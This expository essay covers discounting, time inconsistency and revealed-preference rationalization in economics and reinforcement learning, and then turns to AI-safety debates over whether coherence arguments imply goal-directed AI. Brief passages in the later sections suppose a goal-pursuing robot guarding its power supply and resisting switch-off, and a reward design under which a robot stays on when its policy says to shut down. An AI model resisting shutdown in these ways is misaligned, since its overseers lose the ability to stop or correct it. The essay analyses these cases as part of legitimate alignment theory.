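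Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, let the average change with the time elapsed, so that the agent keeps pursuing the total it had reason to maximize at the start, which makes it resolute in the terms used here. They compared the two designs on 50 Atari games with the same hyperbolic schedule, training each agent three times per game on 40 million frames. The resolute design did better in 39 games, with a mean improvement of 39.89 percent and a median of 18.14 percent. It also beat an agent that knew the elapsed time but still restarted its discounting, so the gain didn't come only from knowing the elapsed time.

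The experiment shows that two agents with the same rewards and the same schedule can perform very differently, so a description that gives only the reward and the schedule leaves out something important. The experiment wasn't meant to show that agents play Atari better with hyperbolic discounting than with exponential discounting.

A rationalizer who can also vary the agent's attitude to risk can explain still more behavior. In another example from Moghimi and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid to reach one of six targets, which differ in payoff, distance and risk. The researchers combined two discount schedules, one exponential and one hyperbolic, with three levels of risk aversion. Each of the six combinations made a different target the best choice, so an observer could explain a trip to any of them without changing the payoffs.

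### Inconsistent spenders who look consistent

When people spread spending over time, it may be impossible to tell from their spending that their plans changed. Suppose a woman has $33 to spend over three days, with constant prices and no interest. Her reward is logarithmic, and her delay weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. On the first day, her best plan is to spend in proportion to the weights: $18, $9 and $6. She spends the $18. On the second day she has $15 left and her weights are 1 and 1/2, so she spends $10 and leaves $5.

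The previous section's method turns spending of $18, $10 and $5 into a calendar schedule of 1, 0.56 and 0.28. A woman with that schedule would spend the same amounts without ever changing her mind. This holds for any starting sum, because on any given day both women spend the same share of what they have.

It doesn't matter here whether the first woman is naïve or sophisticated. If she is sophisticated, she knows that on the second day she will spend two thirds of whatever is left, but with logarithmic reward this doesn't affect how much she wants to leave. Only a resolute woman would spend $18, $9 and $6.

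Economists have proved several general results of this kind. Feigenbaum credits Robert Barro with showing in 1999 that a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter can be indistinguishable from an exponential one in infinite-horizon models of economic growth. In 2013, Frank Caliendo and Scott Findley proved an equivalence for naïve discounters with logarithmic reward who spread spending over a lifetime. Feigenbaum extends their result to the family of reward functions in the previous section's table. Under the conditions described in that section, for any delay schedule a household follows naïvely, some calendar schedule produces the same spending.

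In Feigenbaum's example, a household lives from age 25 to 80, has logarithmic reward, and cares equally about the next 19 years but not at all about anything later. Until 61, it spends like a household that discounts at about 5 percent a year. After that, its horizon covers the rest of its life, so it spends like one that doesn't discount.

Feigenbaum also claims the converse, that every consistent household has a naïve counterpart if interest rates are constant or reward is logarithmic. But the paper's formula gives positive delay weights only if the share of wealth the household spends rises with age. Someone who spends $10 over three days as $5, $2 and $3 spends half her money on the first day and only 40 percent of what is left on the second. A calendar schedule of 1, 0.4 and 0.6 fits this, but a delay schedule would need a weight of −0.5 on a two-day wait. So naïve delay discounting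 explains less than a free calendar schedule in spending problems, although it explained something extra in the gym example.

A researcher could tell the two women apart by asking each of them, on the first day, to commit to either $9 and $6 or $10 and $5 for the remaining two days. The inconsistent woman would choose $9 and $6, and the consistent one $10 and $5. If the inconsistent woman is sophisticated, she would pay up to about 15 cents for a contract that held her to her original plan. If she is naïve, she would see no need for the contract, because she expects to follow the plan anyway. Lattimore and Hutter mention the same kind of evidence in a recovering alcoholic who pours the drink away in the morning to avoid temptation in the evening.

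Feigenbaum thinks such tests are mostly artificial. People often choose between one cookie now and two tomorrow, but seldom have to commit to a choice between one cookie tomorrow and two the day after. That may be true of cookies, but pensions and gym contracts do require people to commit themselves.

### Choices that depend on the menu

A sophisticated agent's choice between two options can depend on a third option that it doesn't take. If the gym only sells memberships that force the buyer to exercise, the agent buys one, because exercising is worth 1 at the start. But the agent stays away if the gym also gives it the third option of buying a membership and then going home.

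The agent's choices between pairs of these courses form a cycle. It prefers exercising to staying away, and staying away to buying a membership and going home. But if it has to buy a membership and can then exercise or go home, it goes home. No single ranking of the three courses fits these choices, so no calendar schedule does either, unless it makes the agent indifferent among them. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar example to prove that a sophisticated agent's behavior need not be optimal under any one set of weights.

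A choice function specifies which option a decision-maker picks from every possible menu. In *Every Choice Function is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, Bossert and Sprumont (2013) prove that for any choice function on a finite set of options, some arrangement of decision-makers, each with a fixed ranking and no ties, produces exactly those choices through backward induction. In backward induction, the last person to decide picks the best remaining option, the person before foresees this and chooses accordingly, and so on back to the first. The decision-makers can be one person's successive selves.

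With three options, there are only four kinds of choice function if we ignore differences that come from renaming the options. The gym example is one of them. In the strangest, a diner picks pizza over pasta, pizza over salad and pasta over salad, but orders salad when all three are available. Five selves are enough to explain this. The first can pass the decision to self A or self B. A chooses between pizza and pasta. B passes the decision to C, who chooses between pizza and salad, or to D, who chooses between pizza and pasta. The table shows what the diner orders if the decision reaches each self.

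| Self | Ranking, best first | All three available | Pizza, pasta | Pizza, salad | Pasta, salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pasta, pizza | Pasta | Pasta | Pizza | Pasta |
| C | Salad, pizza | Salad | Pizza | Salad | Salad |
| D | Pizza, pasta | Pizza | Pizza | Pizza | Pasta |
| B | Pasta, salad, pizza | Salad | Pizza | Salad | Pasta |
| First | Pizza, salad, pasta | Salad | Pizza | Pizza | Pasta |

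When all three dishes are available, the first self wants pizza. But A would choose pasta and B's branch leads to salad, so the first self settles for salad. If salad isn't available, B's branch leads to pizza.

Bossert and Sprumont prove the general case by starting from an ordinary ranking and counting the menus on which the actual choices depart from it. They first build an arrangement for a single exception. If there are more, they take two of them and consider two simpler choice functions, each with one of these exceptions removed. Each simpler function has its own arrangement, and a new first self chooses between the two. On each of those two menus, one arrangement gives the actual choice and the other gives the ordinary one, so the new self only has to prefer the actual choice. The arrangements agree on every other menu. *Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable*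 (Rehbeck 2014) extends the theorem to choices with ties, and *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable* (Li and Tang 2017) extends it to random choices.

The theorem doesn't mean that hyperbolic discounting can explain every choice function, because a hyperbolic discounter's selves all share one reward function and one value of k, whereas the diner's selves share neither. After seeing the choices, the theorist also decides how many selves there are and in what order they move. Pizza appears three times in the diner's arrangement. Bossert and Sprumont point out that if each option may appear only once, some choice functions no longer fit.

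### What inconsistency rules out

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, fix the order of decisions but not each self's ranking. They assume an observer sees what a person does but not what she planned. To exclude trivial explanations, they also require each self to strictly prefer its choice to every alternative.

In two of their examples, a woman goes to a gym or a swimming pool each week, and when she gets there she exercises, sits in the café or goes home. The gym's café is open in the first week and the pool's café in the second.

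Suppose she goes wherever the café is open, but exercises both times. She could be naïve, going there for the café and then changing her mind, but she can't be sophisticated. She exercised at the gym in the first week even though the café there was open, so she would also exercise there with the café closed. If she were sophisticated, she would know this, so her choice of the pool in the second week would mean that she prefers exercising at the pool to exercising at the gym. By the same reasoning, her choice of the gym in the first week would mean the opposite.

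Now suppose she goes to whichever place has its café closed, and exercises there. This time she could be sophisticated, and avoid the open café because she knows she would end up in it. But she can't be naïve. Whatever she planned to do at the pool in the first week was also possible in the second, and whatever she planned to do at the gym in the second week was also possible in the first, yet each week she rejected the other week's plan.

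A consistent woman would do neither of these things. An observer who is free to call her naïve or sophisticated can explain both, but not every pattern of choices. If she goes to the gym both weeks, but exercises when the café is open and goes home when it is closed, the self who decides at the gym has contradicted itself, so neither type fits.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid turn this reasoning into exact tests for cases where the person never makes the same first choice twice. Allowing more than two periods doesn't make sophistication more flexible in these cases. If some set of later selves can explain the choices, so can later selves who all share one ranking.

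Tests of more specific models can be too lenient. Laura Blow, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford (2021) tested whether people's spending fits sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic discounting, with weights of 1, βγ, βγ² and so on, where β is an extra penalty on everything that isn't immediate. Their test uses first-order conditions, which hold when a very small change in spending brings no gain. For exponential discounting with diminishing returns, spending that meets these conditions is always optimal.

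Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that the guarantee fails for the quasi-hyperbolic model. Over three periods, any spending path passes the test if prices fall throughout and fall by a larger proportion at first. In one of their examples, purchases of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.47 units meet the conditions with β and γ both equal to 0.8. But the first self would be better off buying slightly more or slightly less, so the agent in the fitted model would not have made these purchases.

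## How impatient must an exponential discounter be to follow a given policy?

With exponential discounting and a fixed reward function, a rationalizer can choose only the discount factor γ, which gives them very little freedom. The economists Michele Boldrin and Luigi Montrucchio considered the opposite case, in which γ is fixed and the reward function is free. In *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths* (1986), they proved that any smooth policy can be optimal if γ is small enough.

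Their setting is the theory of economic growth. Suppose a farmer starts each period with a stock of seed x, measured as a share of what the barn can hold, and decides what stock y to carry into the next period. The reward U(x, y) depends on both, because a larger x brings a larger harvest and a larger y leaves less to eat. A policy h gives the next stock for every current stock. The farmer maximizes

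U(x₀, x₁) + γ·U(x₁, x₂) + γ²·U(x₂, x₃) + …

### Building the reward from the policy

The proof starts from the policy and works backward to a reward. In a simple version, we choose a constant K and define

W(x, y) = −y²/2 + y·h(x) − K·x²/2

For any given x, this is a parabola in y with its peak at y = h(x). The height of the peak is

V(x) = h(x)²/2 − K·x²/2

Now let the reward be

U(x, y) = W(x, y) − γ·V(y)

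To check that h is optimal, we use the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state is the best available total of reward now and discounted value next period:

V(x) = max over y of [U(x, y) + γ·V(y)]

The two terms in γ cancel, so the expression in brackets is W(x, y). Its maximum is V(x), reached only at y = h(x). So V is the value function and h is the only optimal policy.

None of these steps depends on γ. The construction works for a farmer who barely considers next year and for one who values it almost as much as this year. Rearranging the reward shows why:

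U(x, y) = −(y − h(x))²/2 + V(x) − γ·V(y)

The first term penalizes departures from h. The other two don't affect the farmer's choices, because along any path the −γ·V(x₁) from the first period cancels the +γ·V(x₁) from the second, and so on, leaving only V(x₀). The farmer's goal is therefore like that of the robot that lost a point whenever it failed to switch rooms, and the fit is just as trivial.

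### Why concavity requires impatience

Boldrin and Montrucchio's result is interesting because their reward function U is also concave, a condition economists normally impose. Concavity means that the average of two moves earns at least the average of their rewards. If going from a stock of 0.2 to 0.4 earns 5, and going from 0.6 to 0.8 earns 9, then going from 0.4 to 0.6 must earn at least 7. Economists usually justify concavity by diminishing returns, together with the possibility of running two methods of production side by side at half scale.

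The penalty term alone usually fails this test. For example, the logistic map, h(x) = 4x(1 − x), sends a stock of 0 to 0 and a stock of 1/2 to 1. Both moves follow h, so their penalty is zero. Their average is a move from 1/4 to 1/2, but h sends 1/4 to 3/4, so the average move has a penalty of about 0.03.

The terms V(x) − γ·V(y) can make U concave. A larger K makes V more concave, which makes U more concave in x. It also makes U less concave in y, because V(y) enters with a minus sign. A small γ reduces this second effect, which is why concavity requires impatience.

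For the logistic map, K = 20 and γ = 0.01 give a reward that is concave everywhere. (If we add 150x − 1.5y, the reward also rises with the stock and falls with the amount saved, as it should for a farmer. The discounted sum of the added terms is 150·x₀ along every path, so they don't change the farmer's choices.) A farmer with this reward behaves chaotically, meaning that tiny differences in the starting stock soon become large ones. A farmer who starts with a stock of 0.300 has 0.04 after ten periods, while one who starts with 0.301 has 0.62. The model has no randomness, and the farmer foresees the whole path of the stock.

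No choice of K keeps this reward concave if γ is above about 0.014. The first published examples of chaotic optimal growth also had discount factors near 0.01, so a reward lost 99 percent of its value if it arrived one period later. Someone could reasonably have concluded that only extremely impatient agents would behave this way.

### The exact bounds

Much of this impatience came from the form of the reward. In 1999 Tapan Mitra and Gerhard Sorger worked out which policies can be optimal for a given γ when any concave reward is allowed. Sorger surveys and extends their results in *Some notes on discount factor restrictions for dynamic optimization problems* (2008).

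One of them uses the policy's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the policy can widen the gap between two states in one period. A policy with Lipschitz constant L can be optimal whenever

γ ≤ 1/L²

To see why, take V(x) = −x²/2. For each pair x and y, define U(x, y) as the smallest value that the expression

z²/2 − z·x + γ·h(z)·y − γ·h(z)²/2

takes as z ranges over all the states. For each z this expression is linear in x and y, and the smallest of a set of linear functions is always concave. Setting z = x shows that U(x, y) + γ·V(y) is at most V(x) − γ·(y − h(x))²/2, so no choice of y can beat V(x), and any y other than h(x) falls short of it.

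It remains to check that y = h(x) reaches V(x), which requires z = x to give the smallest value there. Any other z gives a value higher by

½·[(z − x)² − γ·(h(z) − h(x))²]

The policy multiplies the gap between z and x by at most L, so this can't be negative if γL² is less than or equal to 1.

The logistic map is steepest at 0 and 1, which gives L = 4, so it can be optimal for γ ≤ 1/16. The tent map doubles any stock up to 1/2 and sends a larger stock x to 2(1 − x). It has L = 2 and can be optimal for γ ≤ 1/4. The policy h(x) = 1 − x, a continuous version of the robot's "always switch", has L = 1 and can be optimal for every γ. Its penalty, −(x + y − 1)², is concave without modification.

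To show that a more patient farmer could not follow the tent map, we need a condition that any concave reward imposes. Let p(x) be the slope of the value function at x, which is what a little more seed is worth to the farmer. For any two states x and z,

(p(x) − p(z))·(z − x) ≥ γ·(p(h(x)) − p(h(z)))·(h(z) − h(x))

This limits how far apart two farmers with similar stocks can plan to be next period. The tent map sends 0, 1/2 and 1 to 0, 1 and 0. Applying the condition to 0 and 1/2, and then to 1/2 and 1, gives

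½·(p(0) − p(½)) ≥ γ·(p(0) − p(1))

½·(p(½) − p(1)) ≥ γ·(p(0) − p(1))

Adding these gives ½·(p(0) − p(1)) ≥ 2γ·(p(0) − p(1)). Extra seed is worth more to a farmer with none than to one with a full barn, so p(0) − p(1) is positive. Therefore γ can be at most 1/4.

The same argument applies to the logistic map, which also sends 0, 1/2 and 1 to 0, 1 and 0. To bring its limit down to 1/16, we have to assume that V is smooth. Sorger shows that a twice-differentiable V must satisfy

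γ·V″(h(x))·h′(x)² ≥ V″(x)

At x = 0, a fixed point where the logistic map has slope 4, this becomes 16γ·V″(0) ≥ V″(0). If V″(0) is finite and negative, γ can be at most 1/16. Without this smoothness assumption γ can be larger, since a value function with V″(x) = −1/√(x(1 − x)), which is unbounded near 0 and 1, permits the logistic map with γ = 1/8.

The tent and logistic maps describe the same movements with the states renamed. If z follows the tent map, then sin²(πz/2) follows the logistic map. Yet with smooth value functions, the most patient agent who can follow the tent map has a γ of 1/4, compared with 1/16 for the logistic map. Renaming the states turns some concave rewards into rewards that aren't concave, so a bound on γ is meaningful only if the state has natural units, such as tons of seed.

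### Cycles

A cycle of three periods is a simple pattern that rules out patience. Suppose the stock goes from a low level a to a middle level b, then to a high level c, and then back to a. Let s be the fraction of the distance from a to c that lies between a and b, and let r be the fraction of the fall in p between a and c that occurs between a and b. The condition on pairs of states then requires

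s·r ≥ γ·(1 − s)·(1 − r) and (1 − s)·(1 − r) ≥ γ

A larger first step raises the limit that the first inequality places on γ but lowers the limit from the second. The best compromise is s = r ≈ 0.382, where both inequalities limit γ to (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382.

Tapan Mitra established this figure, as did Nishimura and Yano independently in *On the Least Upper Bound of Discount Factors…* (1996). Three-period cycles require a γ below it and exist for γ arbitrarily close to it. The 2012 reprint of Nishimura and Yano's paper mentions earlier examples with γ around 0.36. Sorger's *Period Three Implies Heavy Discounting* (1994) had already shown that agents in such a cycle must discount at more than 82 percent a period, which corresponds to a γ below about 0.55. The exact bound raises this rate to 162 percent.

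Longer cycles don't always need more impatience. A stock that cycles through four levels can visit them in six different orders. Reversing the ranking of the levels, so that the highest becomes the lowest, turns some of these orders into each other, which leaves four distinct types. Sorger finds that the limit on γ depends on the type. The table shows one order of each type, with the levels numbered from lowest to highest.

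| Order in which the stock visits the levels | Limit on γ |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 2, 3, then back to 1 | None |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, then back to 1 | At most 0.296 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3, then back to 1 | At most 0.172 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2, then back to 1 | At most 0.172 |

In the first row the stock alternates between the two low levels and the two high ones, much as it does under h(x) = 1 − x. Sorger proves that for any γ below 1, some cycle of each length 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on is possible, by repeatedly fitting a shrunken copy of one policy into the next. So an economist who sees a four-period cycle has to know the order of the levels to conclude anything about patience.

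### Can patient agents behave chaotically?

Chaos is possible for any γ below 1, but it has to be milder for patient agents. Sorger measures it by topological entropy, κ, the rate at which paths that start out looking the same become distinguishable. Under the tent map, the number of paths an observer can tell apart roughly doubles each period, so κ is ln 2. Several economists proved in the 1990s that γ can be at most e^(−κ), which gives 1/2 for the tent map. Mitra asked in 2000 whether a tighter bound held. Sorger shows that if V is smooth enough, γ can be at most e^(−2κ), which gives the correct figure of 1/4.

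More patient agents can follow flatter tent maps. Let h(x) = min{Lx, L(1 − x)}, with L between 1 and 2. This policy has entropy ln L, so it is chaotic for any L above 1, and the rule γ ≤ 1/L² determines which agents can follow it. From any starting level strictly between 0 and 1, the farmer's stock eventually stays within a band of width L(L − 1)/2.

| Discount factor | Steepest tent allowed | Width of the band, as a share of the full range |
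|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 0.50 | 1.41 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 1.05 | 2.9% |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.3% |
| 0.99 | 1.005 | 0.25% |

With γ = 0.95, the farmer's stock is still unpredictable in the long run, but it varies by little more than 1 percent of what the barn can hold. An economist with slightly inaccurate data would probably describe it as constant. (Other policies may allow larger swings, since these figures are only for symmetrical tents.)

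Kaushik Mitra (1998), in *On capital accumulation paths in a neoclassical stochastic growth model*, extends Boldrin and Montrucchio's theorem to models with random shocks to preferences or technology, where one can still choose the reward to fit the policy. An economist who sees irregular growth therefore can't assume that the shocks cause all of the irregularity.

### Policies that are never optimal

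Some policies can't be optimal for any γ above zero, however small. The optimal policy must be continuous if the reward is concave, V is strictly concave, and any mixture of two feasible moves is feasible. Under these conditions, a farmer who sells nothing when the stock is at 0.79 but almost all of it when it reaches 0.8 can't be following an optimal policy.

A policy can also be continuous and still separate neighboring states too fast. Suppose a farmer with exactly half a barn keeps it that way, and from any other stock, next period's distance from 1/2 is the cube root of the current distance. Distances are scaled so that the ends of the range are 1 unit from 1/2. Starting from 0.501, the stock goes to 0.563, 0.751 and 0.897. The factor by which the distance grows in the first period increases without bound as the starting stock approaches 1/2. For every positive γ, a concave reward puts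 a finite upper bound on this factor near a resting point inside the range, so no exponential discounter with a concave reward would follow this policy.

But policies with jumps are common in real life. Shops let their shelves run down and then place a large order, and people keep a car for years and then replace it. These are sensible responses to fixed costs, such as a delivery charge that is the same for one box as for fifty. Fixed costs make the reward non-concave, so when an observed policy violates one of these bounds, an economist should doubt the concavity assumption at least as much as the agent's rationality.

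### What patience does when the reward is fixed

So far the reward has changed with the policy we wanted to explain. *Turnpike theorems* describe what happens if the reward stays the same and the agent becomes more patient. Under suitable conditions, an optimal path from any starting point then approaches a steady state and stays near it. Samuelson and two coauthors introduced the name in 1958. On a long trip it is worth making a detour to reach the highway, and an economy with a distant goal likewise does best to spend most of the time near its most productive balance.

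A small example shows the effect. Let x be the distance of the farmer's stock above or below some target, on a scale from −1 to 1, and let the reward be

U(x, y) = −1.25x² − 0.25y² − xy

The reward is concave, and its maximum is 0, which the farmer gets by staying at the target. But a farmer who starts slightly above the target gains a little now by going below it, because −xy is then positive. The loss comes next period, when the farmer starts away from the target again. The table gives the factor that multiplies the distance from the target each period when the stock is near it. The minus sign means the stock also crosses to the other side of the target.

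| Discount factor | Change in distance each period |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | × −1.38 |
| 0.33 | × −1.00 |
| 0.50 | × −0.72 |
| 0.90 | × −0.42 |

An impatient farmer with γ = 0.2 makes the stock swing more and more widely until it alternates between −1 and 1, where the reward is −0.5 every period. The farmer foresees this outcome but gives it little weight. If γ is above 1/3, the swings shrink and the stock returns to the target.

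Turnpike theorems are compatible with the results on chaos because the reward and the discount factor are chosen in opposite orders. In a turnpike theorem, we choose the reward first, and some level of patience, here 1/3, is then enough to make paths settle down. In Mitra and Sorger's results, we choose γ first and then look for a reward. However high γ is, some concave reward still produces chaos, so no single level of patience prevents chaos for every agent.

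Economists often have independent evidence about the reward, such as data on technology, which narrows the possibilities much more than concavity does. In *Exact parametric restrictions for 3-cycles in the RSS model*, Deng, Khan and Mitra (2020) find exactly when a particular two-sector growth model has three-period cycles. The answer depends on the productivity of labor and the depreciation of capital as well as on γ. A γ below 0.382 is necessary for a three-period cycle, but it doesn't guarantee one for an agent with a given technology.

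### How long is a period?

Whether a γ of 1/16 is absurd depends on how much time passes between decisions. If the farmer decides once a year, the discount rate is 1,500 percent a year. If each period is a thirty-year generation, the annual discount factor is about 0.91, because 0.91 to the thirtieth power is roughly 1/16.

| Policy | Highest γ per period | Annual factor, thirty-year periods | Annual discount rate |
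|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic map, as in the first examples | about 0.01 | 0.86 | 17% |
| Logistic map, with a smooth value function | 0.0625 | 0.91 | 9.7% |
| Tent map | 0.25 | 0.95 | 4.7% |
| Three-period cycle | just under 0.382 | 0.97 | 3.3% |

These annual rates are unremarkable. Most people leaving the US military in the 1990s chose as if they discounted at more than 17 percent a year, about the rate in the first row. Economists often use rates of 3 to 5 percent for long-term planning, so even the rates in the last two rows are fairly ordinary.

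But an economist can't just declare that a period lasts thirty years, because the period in these models is the time between one decision and the next, and a farmer can usually change the amount of seed in the barn every year. Nor can a logistic map over thirty years be split into thirty gentler yearly steps that a patient farmer would accept, because no continuous yearly policy for a single stock produces that map when repeated. The yearly policy would have to rise and fall at least once to produce the map's hump, and it would have to cover the whole range of stocks. Such a policy already has more than one turning point after two years, whereas the logistic map has only one. The thirty-year reading therefore works only if the farmer commits for thirty years at a time, as someone planting slow-growing timber might, or if the farmer's decisions depend on something besides the stock.

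## If every policy maximizes some utility function, what does the description tell us?

Boldrin and Montrucchio's reward function penalizes every departure from the policy, and they needed impatience only to keep that function concave. If concavity isn't required, the penalty alone rationalizes any policy. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this fact to challenge a popular argument about advanced AI in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

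Shah's construction assigns utility to an action a taken after a history h:

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π gets 1 at every step, and one that departs from it gets 0 at least once. So every policy maximizes some utility function, even if it seems to have no purpose. Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches, perhaps because someone has connected a random number generator to its motors. Shah remarked in a later discussion that if the robot breaks down after an hour, it must have been maximizing a function that gave 1 to breaking down at exactly that moment.

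A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible, by contrast, would have a reason to protect its power supply and to stop people from switching it off. Shah's formula fits both robots, so an observer who knows only that it fits can't tell which one to expect.

Before Shah's post, Dewey (2011) had shown in *Learning what to value* how to rewrite any agent A as a utility maximizer. The new agent simulates A, gives utility 1 to the action A would take, and then picks the action with the highest utility. The last two steps don't affect its behavior, since the simulation already determines the action. Dewey noted that it would be convenient to find behavior typical of such maximizers, but there can't be any, because every agent is one.

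In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues used a similar construction to show that some reward function would make an AI behave as its user intends. The function gives a reward every few steps exactly when the history so far belongs to H, the set of acceptable histories. They then turned to harder questions, such as whether a machine could learn this function from a reasonable amount of human feedback. The construction proves that a suitable reward function exists, but it doesn't explain behavior we have already seen.

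### Where discounting comes in

The choice of discount schedule doesn't matter in Shah's construction. An agent that departs from π at time t loses d(t) and gains nothing, so π is optimal under any schedule of positive weights, and naïve, resolute and sophisticated robots all twitch in the same way.

A co-author of the reward-modeling paper pointed out that giving a reward of 1 for following π and 0 for departing from it can fail when a task can end early. Suppose that under π a robot should switch itself off now, but keep working if it misses the moment. Switching off gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Staying on gives 0 now and 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ), so a robot with γ above 1/2 stays on. We can avoid this by giving 0 for following π and −1 for departing from it, as with the robot that switched rooms. Giving a reward only while the whole history fits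 π also works, but an agent that has departed once then has no reason to prefer one action over another.

Discounting can matter when the reward can depend on a robot's location but not directly on its actions. Suppose the robot can reach a small charger in one step or a large one in two, and parks afterwards. If the chargers are worth 1 and 3 and the discount factor is γ, the robot goes to the large one when 3γ² > γ, or γ > 1/3. An observer who knows what the chargers are worth therefore learns something about γ from the robot's choice.

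An observer who is free to choose their worth learns nothing. A robot with γ = 0.9 also goes to the small charger if that one is worth more than 2.7. In general, suppose each move has a certain result and we can give every state a value V such that the policy always moves to the most valuable state within reach. We then set

R(s) = V(s) − γ·V(next state under the policy)

This makes the policy optimal for any discount factor γ between 0 and 1, through the same cancellation as in Boldrin and Montrucchio's proof. Limiting the reward to states still excludes some policies, such as "always switch", but the choice of γ doesn't affect which policies are excluded unless something else, such as known prices, also limits the reward.

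### From intelligence to goals

The argument Shah wanted to block starts from the idea that a machine much smarter than people would make no mistakes that people could spot. According to coherence arguments, anyone who doesn't maximize expected utility makes such mistakes, for example by paying for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. The machine would therefore maximize expected utility, and so it would pursue goals, which would lead it to gather resources and resist being switched off.

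Shah accepts that such a machine would look like an expected-utility maximizer, but this doesn't show that it has goals. The twitching robot also looks like an expected-utility maximizer, as does an agent that always takes the action starting with the letter A, or one that follows a table of random actions. Any of these agents could in principle be intelligent, since it might contain an excellent model of the future that never influences what it does.

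Shah agrees that nobody would build the machines in these examples, but points out that this is a fact about what people choose to build, not about the mathematics of utility. He also expects that a machine with an explicit utility function would usually pursue goals, because such a function would have to be fairly simple.

A utility function over actions can also describe a useful machine. Suppose a delivery van's utility function gives 1 to the fastest legal maneuver at each moment and 0 to everything else. The van would deliver parcels efficiently and never break the speed limit, even if speeding once would save a whole day's work. Developers might still find it easier to reward the van for parcels delivered, since checking that a parcel has arrived is easier than judging every maneuver. That is a practical reason to expect machines that pursue results, and it doesn't follow from their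 having a utility function.

### Whole histories and momentary states

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem behind coherence arguments. It concerns preferences among lotteries, such as a 20 percent chance of one outcome and an 80 percent chance of another. If a person's preferences satisfy four axioms, she maximizes the expected value of some utility function.

| Axiom | What it requires |
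|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare any two lotteries, if only to say they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z |
| Continuity | If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse |
| Independence | If she prefers X to Y, she prefers a half chance of X to a half chance of Y when the other half is the same |

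Shah describes the theorem as a way of writing down choices compactly. With ten outcomes, there are 45 pairs to choose between and infinitely many lotteries, but ten utilities determine every choice. This saving disappears if each outcome is an entire history. For the robot in two rooms, a utility function over histories uses 1,024 numbers to account for ten moves.

If outcomes are whole histories, it is also impossible to catch anyone violating the axioms. In a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. This violates independence, because the second pair is the first with each chance of winning multiplied by 0.11. But when outcomes include the whole history, winning nothing after turning down a certain million is a different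 outcome from winning nothing when no certain prize was available, so the same choices no longer violate independence.

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo describes a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are momentary states of the world, and the traveler could have stayed put, then paying to travel in a circle shows inconsistent preferences. But if outcomes are whole histories, the traveler's preferences may be consistent, because they could include a preference for round trips.

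Judging by states gives the axioms more force, but it excludes some reasonable goals. Ngo mentions an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not show whether she succeeded. The traveler also never returns to exactly the same state, since he is older and remembers the trip. To call him inconsistent, we have to decide that these differences don't count, and the theorem gives no rule for deciding that.

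Ngo concluded that it was better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behavior and to talk openly about goal-directedness instead, even though that idea is vague. He later lost confidence in his two definitions, but not in the general point. John Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to give coherence more content by requiring goals to be about later outcomes, which a later section discusses.

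### Pressure toward coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objected that Shah's argument is only about what is logically possible, and that coherence could make some kinds of behavior much more likely without ruling any out. She also argued that an agent can look coherent from the outside while its actual preferences conflict, and that such an agent may have a reason to change.

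Her example is an assistant that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by giving up everything except the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for less than it could have had for $5. If it really wants a good membership and a low price, but weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of deals. Both the assistant and its makers then have a reason to change how it chooses.

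Grace thinks such reforms would usually produce more goal-directed agents. Suppose a creature will trade one red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, and loses balls because its price keeps changing. It is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to come to want one particular sequence of trades. It will then waste fewer balls and so pursue them more effectively. But Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. She also doubts that it affects a creature with nothing like preferences, such as a robot that twitches according to random numbers.

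In their discussion, Shah and Grace mostly agreed. An agent that weakly has goals, meaning that it has some drive toward something at least sometimes, may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently. But Shah denies that the theorems show that an intelligent agent must have even a weak goal. He did not find it obvious that an expert system, or the language model GPT-3, cared about anything. In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger suggested replacing "imply" with "entail" in the title of Shah's post, because people often use "imply" to mean "make more likely", and the title now uses "entail".

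AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives coherence a similarly modest role, as a possible reason for systems that are already somewhat goal-directed to become more so. Training can provide the initial goal-directedness. If developers reward a system for results, they will tend to weed out habits such as spending resources only to end up back where it started. A forecast based on this effect can be no more reliable than its assumptions about how people will train AI.

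Ngo thought this exchange missed the deeper problem that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to maximize expected utility. He compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but a person has no such number inside. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that theorems showing doctors how to prioritize patients using health points would be a great advance. Ngo agreed, but said that health points would still mislead anyone trying to design an artificial liver, who needs to understand cells and tissues. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, similarly suggests that clarifying what goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop can matter more than modeling how it makes decisions.

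### Do incoherent agents have to lose?

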